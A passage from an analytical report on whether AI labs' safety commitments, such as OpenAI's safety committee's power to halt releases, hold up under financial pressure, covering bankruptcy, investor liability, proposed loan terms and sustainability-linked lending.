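The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. The committee can order safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The Foundation must notify California before it makes any material change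 to the committee's authority.

When OpenAI's directors decide a safety or security issue, they may consider only the company's mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that they may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to weigh. A loan payment that was due would therefore not be a lawful reason for a director to vote to end a six-month delay. A director could still argue that OpenAI must survive to pursue its mission, and a court would struggle to separate that argument from a financial one.

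The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so the state might have to go to court to stop a deal. If OpenAI couldn't meet the next week's payroll, it would probably ask the state to act in less than 21 days.

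Critics disagree about how much protection this provides. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called it a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, but noted that a non-public document from September 2024 appears to define the committee's powers. It also raised the concern that the Foundation's directors could have a financial reason to favour speed, because the Foundation has a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

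*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. One critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle whether the Foundation's control is real, since the public explanation came from the company's safety chief and didn't show whether the committee had intervened.

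The attorneys general have continued to watch OpenAI. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware had served the company with an investigative subpoena. A subpoena doesn't establish wrongdoing, but few safety pledges give any public official a reason to issue one.

### Do the undertakings bind investors or a buyer?

California's memorandum binds only the state and the OpenAI nonprofit. A lender can still demand repayment, and Microsoft can still use its licence. Some of the memorandum's promises are also in the company's charter, which applies to every shareholder, so those promises bind investors indirectly.

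Shareholders can put limited pressure on the board by removing directors. Not For Private Gain reports that removal takes a two-thirds vote, and that shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26 percent of the company after the restructuring, so if it had opposed a removal then, the others would have needed about 90 percent of the remaining shares. Later funding rounds may have reduced its percentage and made a removal easier. But investors who removed a cautious director still couldn't choose the replacement, because only the Foundation can do that.

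The Foundation must also approve any sale of the company or its material assets, so it can refuse a buyer that won't continue the safety tests, or make those tests a condition of the sale. The memorandum's list of decisions that need approval doesn't include borrowing, pledging assets to a lender or granting a licence. A lab in distress could use any of these to raise cash, although the safety committee might object if one of them affected a model's security.

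A buyer that acquired only the weights would not become a party to the memorandum. In Chapter 11, the Foundation and the attorneys general could oppose the sale, but a judge might approve it over their objections. The Bankruptcy Code requires a nonprofit's sales to follow state law on charitable property, but OpenAI's business belongs to a for-profit corporation. The undertakings therefore work best before a bankruptcy, while the Foundation can still choose whether to sell and to whom.

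### Liability for misleading investors and customers

A listed lab can owe its shareholders damages if it misleads them about a safety pledge. Investors who bought shares under a registration statement can sue the company without proving that it intended to deceive them. They must show that the registration statement was false or misleading when it took effect, on a subject that matters to a reasonable investor. Abandoning a pledge later doesn't prove that the original promise was false.

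Suppose a lab's registration statement says that it always completes external safety tests before release, but it has already skipped them twice. The shares sell for $83 and fall to $60 after the skipped tests become public. An investor could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that had another cause. If the shares stayed above $83 because skipping the tests had increased profits, the investor would have no such loss to recover, even if the model was dangerous.

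Telling investors that the pledge may change reduces this liability, because they can't reasonably treat a revisable policy as permanent. But a company can't describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue claims that Google's parent had warned of possible security problems without revealing one it had already found. A lab that had already decided to drop its pledge could face a similar claim if it told investors only that its policy "may change".

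Consumer protection law applies a similar test to claims made to customers. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A clear notice that the policy may change also helps a lab here, though small print usually can't correct a prominent false promise.

These rules make it risky to lie about a pledge, but they don't require a lab to make one or keep it. They may even encourage lawyers to replace "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing". SB 53 partly counters this by requiring a framework, but it lets the lab decide how strongly to word it.

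### Terms a lab could ask for

Contracts could give a lab more time and money to keep its pledge. The terms below are proposals, and no leading lab's public financing agreement is known to contain them. The last column shows the closest provision a lab has signed.

| Proposed term | What it would do | Nearest signed provision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety exception | Stop a safety delay from causing a covenant breach or a missed revenue target | None known |
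| Postponed milestones | Move deadlines back by the length of the delay | Google can defer money tied to revenue, but this protects Google |
| Cash reserve | Pay bills while a model stays unreleased | Anthropic's restricted account, which protects Broadcom |
| Limits on transferring weights | Require a safety body's consent, or minimum security from the buyer | The OpenAI Foundation's approval of major asset sales |
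| Lenders' acceptance of the safety body | Stop lenders from treating a halt as a default or bypassing it after seizing assets | The committee's approval right, which OpenAI's lenders have not publicly accepted |

A safety exception would help most when a lab soon needs money that an investor has promised. In the earlier example, a lab missed a revenue target during a safety delay and lost a $5 billion payment. With an exception, its cash would last a little over seven months instead of four, enough for a six-month delay.

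Postponing the milestone would give weaker protection, because the money might still arrive too late. Postponement suits a deadline where the only penalty for missing it is losing a right, such as SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI's restructuring.

A cash reserve would work even if every investor refused to help, but it would have to be large. If a delay cut Anthropic's revenue 20 percent below its third-quarter level for six months, replacing the lost sales would take $6.8 billion, and a 60 percent cut would take $20.4 billion. If Anthropic borrowed the larger sum at 9 percent and earned 4 percent on it, the reserve would cost about $1 billion a year. Anthropic could instead set aside some of the money from its offering, but creditors could probably reach an ordinary bank account in bankruptcy. A separate trust that could spend the money only on a safety delay would be safer, especially if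 Anthropic funded it long before any crisis.

A lab could limit transfers of its model weights by promising never to use them as security for a loan. That would keep a bank from seizing them but wouldn't prevent a bankruptcy sale. Property lenders already sign non-disturbance agreements, in which they promise to honour a tenant's lease if they take over the building. A lender to an AI lab could similarly promise a safety committee that any new owner of the weights would have to respect any halt the committee had placed on their release.

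In a crisis, the lab and the lender might both want revenue quickly, and they could agree to delete any of these terms. The contract should therefore require the safety body's consent to any change and let that body enforce the terms itself.

### What sustainability-linked loans show

Banks already lend on terms that depend on goals other than repayment. In 2017 the Dutch company Philips agreed to a €1 billion credit line whose interest rate depended partly on an outside firm's rating of its sustainability. In a typical sustainability-linked loan, the borrower pays slightly less interest if it meets agreed goals and slightly more if it misses them, but missing a goal usually isn't a default.

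The financial effect is often small. The Italian energy company Enel missed a 2023 emissions target and had to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on some of its bonds. On $10 billion of debt, that would be $25 million a year, a little over three hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A similar charge would not stop a lab from releasing a model early, and it could take cash from a lab that was already running short. These loans suggest that lenders will accept outside checks on a borrower's promises, but they are weaker evidence that the promises will survive a crisis.

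### Cost, abuse and competitors that keep going

Lenders would charge for a safety exception because it weakens an early warning that they might lose money. Suppose an exception raised the annual chance of default on a $10 billion loan by one percentage point, and the lender expected to lose half the loan in a default. The lender would need about $50 million a year in compensation, or another 0.5 percentage points of interest. A rich lab could easily afford that. A lab close to insolvency might find no lender willing to agree at any price, so labs should negotiate the exception while investors are still competing to fund them.

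A lab with weak sales could abuse the exception by describing an ordinary delay as a safety measure. To prevent this, the contract could cap the delay at six months, require the lab to withhold the model from every customer and partner, and have an independent evaluator confirm the safety concern. A cap would reassure lenders, but a serious danger might take longer to fix. The evaluator would also need protection from pressure by the lab, which would want the delay approved, and by lenders, who would want to be repaid.

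Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a contract that would give an independent supervisor inside each lab the power to stop certain training runs and releases. Participating labs would pay for the supervisors through a shared fund, so that no lab paid its own supervisor. The contract would specify the evidence needed for a stop, how long it could last and how a lab could appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a lab facing a very expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. Investors, insurers and cloud companies could discourage this by making supervision a condition of funding, insurance or computing power, but a lender that waived this condition in a crisis would remove that protection.

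None of these contract terms would stop a competitor from releasing a similar model during the delay. The public might gain little safety, while the cautious lab lost customers and found it harder to repay its lenders. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops should take effect only after an agreed number of labs have signed. This would spread the cost, but competitors that agreed to delay products together could face antitrust claims. A law can apply to every lab without such an agreement. However, SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each lab write its own framework, so a competitor with a looser one could lawfully go ahead.
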